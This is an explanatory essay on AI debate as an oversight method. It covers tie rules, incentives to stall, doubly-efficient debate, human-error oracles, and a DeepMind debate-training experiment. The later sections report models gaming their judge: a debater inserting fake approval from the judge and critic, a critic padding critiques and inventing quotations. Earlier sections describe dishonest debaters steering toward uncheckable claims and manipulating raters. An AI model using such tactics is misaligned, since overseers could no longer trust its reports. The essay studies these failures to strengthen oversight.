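Li and colleagues also proved a limit on what any judge can achieve. If a true argument splits *d* times, with a fragility of at least *ρ* at each split, and the judge can check *m* of the final claims, then there is a false version of the argument whose probability of being accepted differs from the true one's by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. If each claim splits into two that must both be true, and there are seven rounds, the difference is at most *m*/128. The limit holds even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob's help. But the proof assumes that human judgement is a black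 box, so the only way to learn whether a final claim is true is to ask for a human judgement.

According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters can do only quick calculations, users can trust debate only for questions in the complexity class MA. The researchers had hoped to go far beyond this class. It contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that a judge can check quickly, using random choices and with little chance of error.

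Another reader proposed that both debaters write out detailed arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote any passage in the other's argument that lacked support. One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to check that many steps, there would be less need for a debate, because an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could read the whole proof. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short or robust enough for this.

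### The interval argument and the true proof

In the interval argument, Bob can't say which claim is false, so Alice's argument stands and she wrongly scores +1. Even if Bob happens to challenge the right interval, he can't show the judge that it contains a divisor. In the true proof, Alice also scores +1, but correctly, because there is no flaw for Bob to show.

A judge who guesses reaches the same two verdicts, but only because each of Alice's claims looks very likely to be true. If unrefuted claims stand, the judge's prior doesn't matter. Alice could divide the possible divisors into only two intervals and still win, even though each claim would then have an even chance of being true.

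An honest author with a correct argument always wins under this rule, provided the judge doesn't mistake a bad objection for a real flaw. But a false answer also wins if Alice can defend it with an argument that Bob can't refute. When the true answer takes a lot of work to find, she can skip that work by picking any answer and building an obfuscated argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse the default in their 2025 protocol, so the author loses if neither debater can find a flaw.

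## Calling a tie

If nobody can show whether the last claim is true, the judge could refuse to pick a winner. A false but unrefuted argument would then earn nothing instead of winning. But Barnes and colleagues worried about forced draws. A dishonest debater might force one with an argument too long for either side to follow, or simply by delaying or creating confusion.

They thought cross-examination might make this easier. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so in one version of their rules the debate goes back to an earlier round whenever a debater gives an answer the opponent did not expect. A debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. The researcher Abram Demski listed other delaying tactics in the discussion of his 2020 question about judging. A debater can refuse to justify a claim, give a circular argument whose loop is longer than the debate, or offer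 a chain of reasons that never ends.

### Who gains from a tie

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the debate ends in a claim the judge can check, a debater with probability *w* of winning has an average score of *w* − (1 − *w*), or 2*w* − 1. This is negative when *w* is below one half, so the debater would do better with a tie. For example, a debater with a 10% chance of winning would average −0.8, and could raise that to 0 by steering the debate to a claim the judge cannot check, so that the judge calls a tie. The opponent's chance of winning is 1 − *w*, so unless the debate is even, one of the two debaters prefers a tie.

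The debater who is stalling may be the honest one. An expert whose true answer sounds absurd to the judge also has a low chance of winning, so the judge can't identify the liar by seeing who stalls.

A reader of *Writeup* found the same threshold in a rule for debates between teams of two. A team could accuse an opponent of changing an answer to suit the later argument. The accuser's teammate then had to guess which of two answers was the opponent's and which came from the opponent's partner, who had seen less of the debate. A correct guess won the debate. A blind guess is right half the time, so the reader pointed out that a dishonest team should accuse as soon as its chance of winning falls below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate.

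A debater can also wait to see how the debate goes and stall only when losing. Suppose a false answer would win 10 debates out of 100 and lose 90, but the debater defending it can turn some of the losses into ties:

| Losses turned into ties | Average reward over all 100 debates | Share of the remaining debates won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 10% |
| 45 | −0.35 | 18% |
| 80 | 0 | 50% |
| 90 | +0.10 | 100% |

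With 80 ties, lying doesn't lower a debater's average score. With 90, the liar scores higher than the honest opponent, because the liar still has its wins and no losses.

If both debaters can always reach an uncheckable claim, whichever is losing will do so, and every debate will end in a tie with a score of zero. A true answer then scores no higher than a false one, so training favours neither. In the discussion of Demski's question, Vanessa Kosoy argued that a tie need not stop the learning, because a training algorithm can keep searching for strategies that score above zero. But that helps only if the opponent cannot respond to every such strategy by forcing another tie.

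Graded rewards allow partial ties. Under Bowman's scheme, a losing debater can reduce its penalty without bringing the judge all the way to 50-50. With the 2*p* − 1 formula, raising the judge's confidence in the debater's side from 5% to 40% reduces the penalty from 0.9 to 0.2.

### Discarding tied debates

The developers could instead leave tied debates out of training. This matters for methods that reinforce a move according to how much better the result was than expected. A debater who expects −0.8 but stalls and gets 0 has done better than expected, so training reinforces the stalling unless the developers discard the debate.

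But discarding debates still rewards the lie that came before the stalling, because training now counts only the debates that remain, shown in the last column of the table. A liar who escapes 80 of 90 losses appears to win half the time, and one who escapes all 90 appears never to lose. Discarding would be harmless if uncheckable claims turned up at random, but the debaters can steer the debate toward them.

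Calling a tie also limits training to questions the judge could settle. The system's answers to other questions depend on how well the honesty it learned in training carries over, and no reward corrects those answers if it doesn't.

Christiano suggested a similar step for debates in which both debaters give the same answer. They have nothing to argue about, so the trainer can draw new answers or move on to another question. abramdemski objected that moving on leaves no training signal where the debaters agree, and that their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is good. Two debaters who agree on a convenient falsehood would keep giving it. The same could happen with a falsehood that always leads to an uncheckable claim.

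### Making both debaters lose

If both debaters lose a point for a tie, neither gains by forcing one. A debater who is certain to lose gets −1 either way, and one with any chance of winning does better on average by continuing. More generally, if each debater loses *x* points for a tie, forcing one is better than continuing only when the debater's chance of winning, *w*, is below (1 − *x*)/2. This threshold falls from one half when *x* is 0 to zero when *x* is 1.

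Vojtěch Kovařík argued in 2020 that such a penalty would probably break debate. Demski quotes his argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from the same year. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Kovařík concludes that the debater will mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, and keep quiet if it means both debaters lose.

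The arithmetic supports him if the debate was even beforehand and the 5 points apply whenever the judge is not confused. The debater then has a 90% chance of a clear verdict and a 55% chance of winning if there is one. If confusion scores 0, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.09. If confusion scores −1, the value falls to −0.01. Staying silent is worth 0, so the debater does better by saying nothing, and the judge never hears about the fatal flaw.

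A penalty for both sides also lets a losing debater threaten the other. Suppose Bob is about to lose the dispute over the code. He can move it to a library nobody can explain to the judge, which lowers Alice's score from +1 to −1 and leaves his own unchanged. If she expects this, she may give up a point she knows is right or avoid the subject. The two sides have nothing to bargain over in ordinary debate, but here both can gain by avoiding arguments the judge cannot follow. Two copies of the same model, trained against each other, might settle on simple answers that neither challenges.

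Kovařík concluded more generally that any departure from fully opposed rewards is likely to make exposing the opponent's flaws conflict with protecting the total reward the two debaters share. Demski accepted the argument about confused judges but thought a different set of unequal rewards could work.

### Scoring each debater separately

A judge can also decide about each side separately, so that both debaters can be right or both wrong, as in the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran with a proposer and a critic. Kosoy suggested that the judge state a probability that each answer is correct, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first debater gets *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second gets *p*₂ − *p*₁. If the judge thinks the two answers are equally unlikely, both debaters get zero. The rewards always sum to zero, so this scheme doesn't give the debaters a common interest.

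Demski wanted to score every statement so that a debater who has already lied would still have a reason to stop. In his version, the judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A statement that seems to refute the previous one earns +1, and the debater who made the previous one gets −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0.

In his example, somebody asks how to spend $100. The first AI system suggests a kitten. The second objects that the next apartment might not allow pets and suggests bringing donuts to work. The judge agrees, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the people at work are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge agrees again, the second system concedes, and both finish on −1.

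The larger penalty is meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose the debate ends after any given statement with probability *p*, and the opponent will refute a lie if it continues. If being refuted lost the liar only 1 point, a convincing lie would score 1 − (1 − *p*), or *p*, on average. That is always more than the zero for conceding, because the debate sometimes ends before the opponent can refute the lie. With a penalty of 2, the lie scores 1 − 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is negative as long as the debate usually continues. If *p* is 0.1, the lie averages +0.1 under the smaller penalty and −0.8 under the larger one.

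The same penalty can keep an honest debater from refuting a lie. A successful refutation gains one point, but the debater loses two if the liar then convinces the judge with a false reply. The refutation is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as the false reply. If a debater can always find something that convinces the judge, the safest choice is to concede at once to avoid losing more points. Honest debaters would also concede early because they would have nothing to object to, so a short debate doesn't show whether the debaters were honest or just avoiding losses. Early concessions also give the system little practice at answering lies.

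Demski saw one advantage of separate scores in training. In ordinary debate, if the first debater gives the best answer, the second has to find a plausible lie. Even if developers had a tool for detecting lies inside the network, they could not penalize lying without interfering with the game. With separate scores, both debaters can be honest, so developers could penalize lying without this conflict.

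In a note added later, after an exchange with the researcher Rohin Shah, he agreed that if a dishonest debater can keep arguing convincingly forever, a judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any of these scores. He also conceded that he had given little argument for preferring rewards that don't sum to zero. A leaf the judge cannot check causes much the same problem, because his scores depend on the judge recognising a refutation.

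### Charging for another round

If a random draw decides which debater chooses the next claim to examine, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets to choose, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands. By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a remedy for this kind of stalling.

In a debate with recursion payments, each debater says at the end of every round whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

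Suppose a debater who stalls loses *c* points per round and needs *k* rounds to force a tie. Stalling then earns −*kc* instead of 0, so it is better than a verdict only if the debater's chance of winning, *w*, is below (1 − *kc*)/2. With a penalty of 0.02 points per round, ten rounds of stalling lower the threshold from 50% to 40%. A debater with a 45% chance of winning now prefers a verdict, but one with a 10% chance still prefers to stall. Deterring a debater with no chance of winning takes a total penalty of one point, which requires 50 rounds at 0.02 or ten rounds at 0.1.

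The penalty for each round also applies to honest debaters. If Bob needs seven rounds to reach a real flaw and would otherwise get a tie, a penalty of 0.1 points per round makes the search worthwhile only if he has more than an 85% chance of winning at the end. The prime-counting debate takes about twenty rounds, so he would lose two points in penalties to win one. With a penalty of 0.02, he would lose 0.4 points and still have a good reason to continue.

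If the reward a debater gives up for another round goes to the opponent, the two debaters' rewards still sum to zero. If it goes to nobody, both debaters keep more reward when the debate is short, which gives them a small shared interest in leaving claims unexamined. Either rule only determines how long it is worth arguing. When neither debater will give up reward for another round, the judge still has to decide what to do with the last claim.

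### "Undecided" as an answer

A tie may be the right result to report to a user even if it is a poor reward for training. If neither debater knows whether the code fails when two requests arrive in a rare order, "undecided" describes the evidence better than a win for either side. Developers could score the debate another way during training and still tell the user it was undecided.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe a system that can return a verdict of "unresolved". The system is meant for questions such as whether free will exists, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. AI models with different philosophical outlooks challenge one another's claims. A separate model scores each challenge and each reply from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, then combines the two scores using weights set by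 the user. If the combined scores of the challenge and the reply differ by less than a chosen threshold, the exchange is unresolved.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1. A challenge scores 0.7 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the reply scores 0.5 and 0.7. The challenge wins by 0.2 if only logic counts, and the reply wins by 0.3 if only ethics counts. With equal weights the scores are 0.55 and 0.6, a gap below the threshold, so the verdict is "unresolved". In the researchers' test on free will, a judge using only logic favoured an empiricist, while one using only ethics favoured a believer in the supernatural who presented similar arguments. So whether a debate is unresolved depends partly on the judge's standards. Because the question of free will has no agreed answer, the test can't show whether the judge withheld its verdict when it should have.

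After an unresolved exchange, the defending model has to record an uncertainty beside the disputed claim. If it loses the exchange, it has to weaken its position, while a successful reply strengthens it. The models try to maximise the strength of their overall position, which depends on the number and average strength of their claims but not on the recorded uncertainties. An unclear reply is therefore better for the defender than a lost exchange. The models follow instructions and do not train on the results, so they don't learn to exploit the advantage of unclear replies, but a system trained on the same measure could.

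A user also has to act on an undecided debate. If a company rejects every code change whose debate ends in a tie, Bob can block good code by finding a part of it that the judge can't inspect. If the company accepts these changes, Alice can use the same tactic to get bad code through. Knowing which claim ended the debate and what depends on it would help the user more than a tie alone, because someone else may be able to check that claim.

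### The interval argument and the true proof

A tie gives Alice and Bob 0 in both debates, which is one point away from the correct score each time. Letting unrefuted claims stand gives a score that is off by two points for the interval argument and correct for the true proof. If the two kinds of debate are equally common, both rules are off by one point on average.

Discarding the debates removes both from training. If both sides lose, Bob scores −1 for correctly saying that N is composite, and Alice scores −1 for a correct proof. Under Demski's scores, each debater gets 0 if Bob's unspecific complaint doesn't convince the judge. If it does, Alice gets −2 in both debates. Recursion payments would lead Bob to stop early, because seven rounds at 0.02 each would lower his score by 0.14 and end in a claim that earns him no points.

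A tie gives Alice a reason to look for an argument that the judge can check, because she would score +1 instead of 0. If a claim has no such argument, she scores the same whether the claim is true or false. A tie also gives Bob a reason to make a vague accusation against the true proof, because he can avoid scoring −1 by saying that one of the 128 steps is probably wrong.

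## Consulting an outside source

If a debate ends in a claim that the judge can't check, an outside source may be able to settle it. The judge can ask an expert, look the claim up in a reference text or run a program, and then decide the debate by the answer. Alice wins if her claim turns out to be true; otherwise Bob wins. It is acceptable for the source to be slow or expensive because the judge uses it for only one small claim per debate.

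This rule works best when the debaters know the answer and the judge does not. In the dispute over code, a programmer who knows the library's language could read the function and say who is right. Bob then benefits from leading the debate to a real error, because he can expect the programmer to confirm it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 theory of debate around an outside source called the human-judgement oracle. One debater, Alice, claims that a fixed set of instructions leads to a certain answer. Some of the steps are mechanical, but others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is clear. The oracle supplies a person's answer for each of those steps. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people and take up their time.

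The simplest version assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob follows them too. He points to one step that he thinks Alice got wrong, and to the earlier results that this step uses.
3. The judge reads only that step and those earlier results, and works out what the step should have produced. If the step needs human judgement, the judge puts one question to the oracle.
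4. Alice wins if her result for that step is correct. Otherwise Bob wins.

The judge accepts the earlier results for this test, so an error carried over from an earlier step doesn't count against a later one. If Alice made no mistakes, every step passes. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the results before it, and Bob can find that step by following the instructions himself.

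Both debaters do only slightly more work than it takes to follow the instructions once, and the judge does far less, so the method is called "doubly efficient". Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because any complete record that ends in a false answer contains an error that Bob can find.

This version requires a judge who can look up single steps in a long record. In another version, Alice describes the state of the work at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until one step is left. A million steps take about twenty rounds, as in the prime-counting debate, but the judge has to read a full description of the work at every round.

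The debates continue after training, but without the human answers. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points to a flaw. The oracle therefore affects what the debaters learn, but nobody consults it about the answers people use.

### When people disagree

Human judgement varies, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which the oracle may answer the same question differently each time. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves out a study and states a 75% probability that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

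If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw an answer to the question at random, using Alice's probability, so the debate can continue. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. The answer is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't influence the draw. If Bob never objects, the answer drawn at the final step decides the debate.

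Small errors in the probabilities can add up. If Alice is off by 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the combined effect could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore uses a number *K* to limit how sensitive the conclusion may be. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability must change by less than *K* times that amount.

The number of samples the judge needs depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as constant when *K* is constant, but it can still be very large. Their protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and has the judge draw 192*d*² × log 100 samples. Alice loses if her probability differs from the sample average by 1/(4*d*) or more. Even when *K* is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples for one disputed step, and Alice's 75% has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the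 average. A poll of 100 raters would typically be off by about four points. The protocol guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves on that.

These constants come from a proof, and a working system that accepted more risk could use far fewer raters. Adding raters only improves the estimate of what people tend to say. If three quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, Alice has to say 75% to win.

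### Writing out the whole argument

The theorems apply only to arguments that a person could have checked by reading the entire record, however long that took. Alice must write all of it, and Bob must be able to reproduce it. This seriously restricts an expert who relies on intuition, as the long honest arguments in OpenAI's physics debates showed.

Alice can also supply the instructions herself. In this version, she proposes a plan for the caffeine review and a justification for it, and the instructions are to check the justification and then carry out the plan. The theorem covers the work of checking and defending a plan she already has, but it doesn't limit the work of finding one.

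The requirement to write everything out also explains why the interval argument doesn't contradict the theorem. If N has 600 digits, a full record of Alice's search for divisors would contain roughly 10^300 divisions, too many to write down. She could offer her 128 claims as single steps only if the oracle could settle each of them. But the theory assumes that the debaters can predict the oracle's answers, so Bob would know which claim was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. They list obfuscated arguments as future work in the slides for their 2024 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

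### Why the theory uses two debaters

A powerful but untrusted machine can prove the result of a long calculation to a much weaker checker. The best-known method turns the calculation into equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. This works only if the checker has the exact rules of the calculation. Nobody has such rules for human judgement, and a person can't answer a question that consists of a random point in an equation.

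A proof method "relativises" if it still works when everyone involved can consult a source whose inner workings are unknown. Debate relativises, unlike the polynomial method, because the judge only asks the source an ordinary question about one step. Human judgement is such a source, so a second debater makes up for the judge's inability to examine how it works.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for cases where one AI system is enough. They were concerned that two debaters might differ in ability and that both might lack a reason to tell the truth. Earlier work had ruled out a general solution. If a conclusion depends on every answer from the source, a checker who can question only one system has to verify them all.

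Their main solution is for robust calculations, whose conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the source's answers change. The checker can then test just a sample of the answers. In their most efficient protocol of this kind, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε. They argue that conclusions based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. Developers could add robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

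A second protocol needs only one question to the source, if the source's answers follow a simple enough polynomial. A database can be converted into this form, but human judgement can't, because it isn't a list of entries. Neither protocol helps with the interval argument or the true proof, because one false claim out of 128 is enough to change the conclusion.

### Asking what the question means

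When the final claim is ambiguous, someone needs to settle its wording. Barnes and Christiano gave this job to a "question-definer". For some of their physics problems, even the debaters were unsure which answer was correct or which simplifications to make, and the researchers didn't want the debates to turn into arguments about definitions.

The question-definer had about as much physics knowledge as the judge and could read other problems from the same set to learn their usual assumptions, but did not see the debate or the answer. Debaters could ask, for example, whether to ignore the weight of the air in the bubble in the floating ice cube problem, and everyone would treat the reply as correct.

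A question-definer who doesn't see the debate will find it harder to favour one side, but also won't know why each question is being asked. A debater could then ask for a simplification that sounds harmless but removes the effect that the right answer depends on. The question-definer can also clarify only the original problem. If Alice is vague about one of her own claims, only she or a saved copy of her can say what she meant.

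### Checking quotations

Several experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have let debaters quote from a text that the judge can't see. A program can compare a quotation with the original, so neither side can invent evidence. Elasky and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues also found gains from debate when the judge couldn't see the text. The gains shrank when the judge could see it, which suggests that some of them came from finding the right passages rather than from better checking of the arguments.

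A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose Alice quotes the library's documentation as saying that a function returns its results in order, and leaves out the next sentence, which says this is true only of an older version. Comparing her quotation with the documentation confirms that the words are there, but not that they support her. Bob can quote the missing sentence only if the debate doesn't end on Alice's quotation.

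*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one consultant and there is no second debater. Judges were less accurate than in debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

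### Running code

In their ICML talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrated debate with a dispute that a computer settles. Bitcoin relies on a "one-way" function, which scrambles data in a way nobody is known to be able to undo. One AI system claims that it can reverse this function, but it describes its method in invented jargon that the judge can't assess. After some argument, the other system predicts that the first system's program will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of the inputs in an attached file. The first system supplies its code, the code fails, and the second system wins.

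The judge can reject the claim that the program always works without understanding the method, because one failure refutes it. Passing the test would have been weaker evidence, because the program might fail on other inputs. The judge also needs to know that the code is safe to run, and the example includes an assurance that it is.

Tests are less useful when neither debater knows where a program fails. If Alice's code breaks only when two requests arrive in an order that occurs once in a million runs, then 1,000 test runs will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. Alice benefits from proposing tests like these, and Bob needs to know which order causes the failure to expose it. Some wrong programs pass even carefully prepared tests. CodeContests+, the problem set Elasky and colleagues used for their coding debates, replaced the tests in an earlier collection partly to reduce the number of wrong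 solutions that passed.

### Searching for evidence

Recent fact-checking systems give debaters their own sources. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. Each first answers from the claim alone, then revises its answer in later rounds after reading the other's. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, a judge model decides using the claim, the whole debate, all the retrieved evidence and a score for how consistent and relevant each debater's arguments were.

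The two debaters in Tool-MAD try to agree, so a false claim that both sources support never reaches the judge. *Debating Truth* (2025) has the debaters argue opposite sides from evidence. A moderator model, trained on artificial debates with corrected errors, gives the verdict. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, this system did better than the single-model and multi-model systems its developers compared it with. The developers left very noisy or heavily polluted evidence for future research.

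Both systems address factual claims for which published evidence already exists. A search can retrieve a document's contents but can't establish whether they are correct. Debaters trained to win would learn which unreliable documents the judge accepts, so results from fact-checking systems don't show how well search would work as a source of reward.

### Questions that the source gets wrong

An expert's occasional random mistakes do little harm, because repeated questions can average them out. Predictable mistakes are worse, because if the raters who settle the final claim share a misconception, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards it and an honest one has to steer away. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this problem, too, as future work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when they supervise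 AI systems more capable than themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* has to assume that people reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions they judge.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, weakens this assumption. He supposes that the source is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. To protect against these errors, he lets Bob act as if he had chosen them:

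1. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark no more than a fraction ε of them.
2. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the source's answer with any answer he likes.
3. Alice has to win anyway.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up under any set of errors of that size. Suppose she claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and ε is 5%, measured over those papers. Bob can change the answers about four of them. Alice keeps her majority if 66 papers support her, but loses it if only 50 do.

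Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a question is marked. Cliff returns to the same saved state after each question, so he can't adapt his answers to the course of the debate. The judge tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't found a way around this.

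The protection also depends on which questions are used to measure ε. Suppose raters are wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask. If trained debaters end every debate on one of the questions in that 1%, the raters are wrong every time. Developers can record which questions the debaters reach and measure ε over those, but they would still have to assume that the source is right about nearly all of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in research by AI systems, where training concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

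In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised a problem with measuring ε over a wide range of questions. Only a tiny fraction of all questions matter to any one debate. If Bob knows the topic before he fixes his rule, as he does in Irving's protocol, he can mark every question that could help Alice. Dai gave the example of a debate over whether a particular computer program ever stops, in which Bob could reject all the answers relevant to that program.

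Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and seeing how often their answers differ. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted this second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

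Another commenter objected that one number can't describe human error. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, but manipulated people make the mistakes the manipulator wants. Debaters have a reason to cause such mistakes, for example by wording the final question to suit a rater's preconceptions. Having someone else rewrite the question in neutral terms might help, if that person understands it.

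### The interval argument and the true proof

Even a source that never makes a mistake barely helps if Bob doesn't know which claim to ask about. Suppose it can settle any one of Alice's 128 claims about divisors. Bob can't tell which claim is false, so he picks one at random. The claim he picks is true 127 times out of 128, and each time the source confirms it and Alice wins. Her average score is 126/128, or about 0.98, almost the same as when the judge guesses.

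In the true proof, the source confirms whichever step Bob picks, so Alice always scores +1. Training therefore gives her honest argument only about 0.02 points more than her dishonest one, which is a weak incentive to look for a true answer if finding one takes much more work.

The judge could ask about more claims. In the table, Alice loses the interval argument if any check finds the false claim. The last column is for a judge who initially thinks a 128-step argument is equally likely to contain one false step or none, and who finds no error in the steps checked.

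| Claims checked | Chance of catching Alice in the interval argument | Alice's average score | Judge's confidence after finding no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | +0.98 | 50.2% |
| 32 | 25% | +0.50 | 57% |
| 64 | 50% | 0 | 67% |
| 116 | 91% | −0.81 | 91% |
| 128 | 100% | −1 | 100% |

The judge needs 64 checks to have an even chance of catching Alice, and she can double that number by splitting each interval in two. By then, the judge is relying on the source for most of the work that debate was supposed to save.

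The number of questions the judge needs depends on how large a claim the source can settle. If it could settle half of the range at once, the judge could expose Alice with two questions. If it could settle the whole range, the judge could ask it whether N is prime, without a debate.

Irving's protection against errors doesn't distinguish the two debates either. If Bob may rewrite one answer out of 128, he can have any claim declared false, so he can defeat the true proof as easily as the interval argument. If he may not rewrite any, Alice still has her 127 chances out of 128.

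## Ruling against the side that made the claim

If the judge cannot check a claim and has nobody to ask, it can rule against the debater who made the claim, which is the opposite of letting an unrefuted claim stand. If Alice made the claim, she loses because she could have picked one that the judge was able to verify. Under this flat rule, a case that rests on an uncheckable leaf fails whether the leaf is true or false.

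Under the flat rule, Alice can't win with an obfuscated argument, one whose error nobody can find, because the judge rules against her whenever it can't check her final claim. The judge doesn't have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, but it does have to notice that it can't check the claim, and it can easily miss this when the claim sounds familiar.

### A judge that rejects unproved theorems

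*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear recent example of the rule. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's verdict serves as the reward. In this Google DeepMind training experiment, one AI model wrote and criticised solutions to mathematics problems while a weaker model judged them. The judge's instructions let Alice, the side presenting the solution, use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree. But if she cites an advanced result, such as a theorem or a paper, "without providing a complete proof of the cited result, her solution is incorrect".

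The judge decides what counts as advanced. One borderline case is the lifting-the-exponent lemma, which gives the number of times a prime divides the difference of two powers. Students who enter mathematics competitions know it well, but many mathematics graduates have never seen it. Whether Alice may cite it depends on what the weaker model treats as standard.

The citation rule conflicts with the rest of the judge's instructions, under which Alice wins if her final answer is correct. She can give a correct answer that relies on a real theorem and still lose because she left out the proof. According to the instructions, Alice may also cite results that don't exist. A weak judge may be unable to tell an invented theorem from an obscure one.

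The citation rule also saves the judge work. If the judge finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, her final answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than finding one error. But if a proof is missing, the judge can rule against her without solving the problem.

Alice's solution had no word limit, so she could include a short proof of the lemma. She could not do the same for a theorem whose proof fills a book.

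### What the experiment measured

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

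Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob got the rest. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and his was 0.25. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic and with training on the true answers.

At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of the test problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the true answers. The lead of two percentage points is small, and the researchers attached more importance to accuracy after the peak, which held nearly steady with a critic but fell without one as Alice learned to win votes for wrong answers.

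These figures don't measure the effect of the citation rule, because the judge was told to apply it both with and without a critic. To isolate it, the researchers would have had to repeat the training without the rule. Alice's usual instructions didn't mention the rule, so she could learn of it only through her rewards.

The runs without a critic suggest that the rule is not enough by itself. The judge increasingly accepted unjustified claims, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions.

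In one published example, a boss delivers nine numbered letters during the day, and the secretary always types the one on top of the pile. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 had already been typed by lunchtime. Alice answered 128 and added mock approval from Bob and the judge. The real judge accepted her answer, although the correct one is 704. Alice had wrongly assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. The citation rule did not apply because she presented this assumption as an ordinary step and cited nothing.

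### Objections that nobody can check

Ruling against the side that made the claim gives Bob, the critic, a reason to raise objections that the judge can't assess. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, which didn't limit the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute Bob's advantage to moving second. He can read Alice's solution before choosing his critique, so her solution must withstand any critique he might choose.

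The team solved the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also stop Bob from showing that a solution is wrong.

Instructions to be honest had little effect. In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because conceding earned him nothing. When the researchers weakened the judge by allowing it no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said that she had misread the problem.

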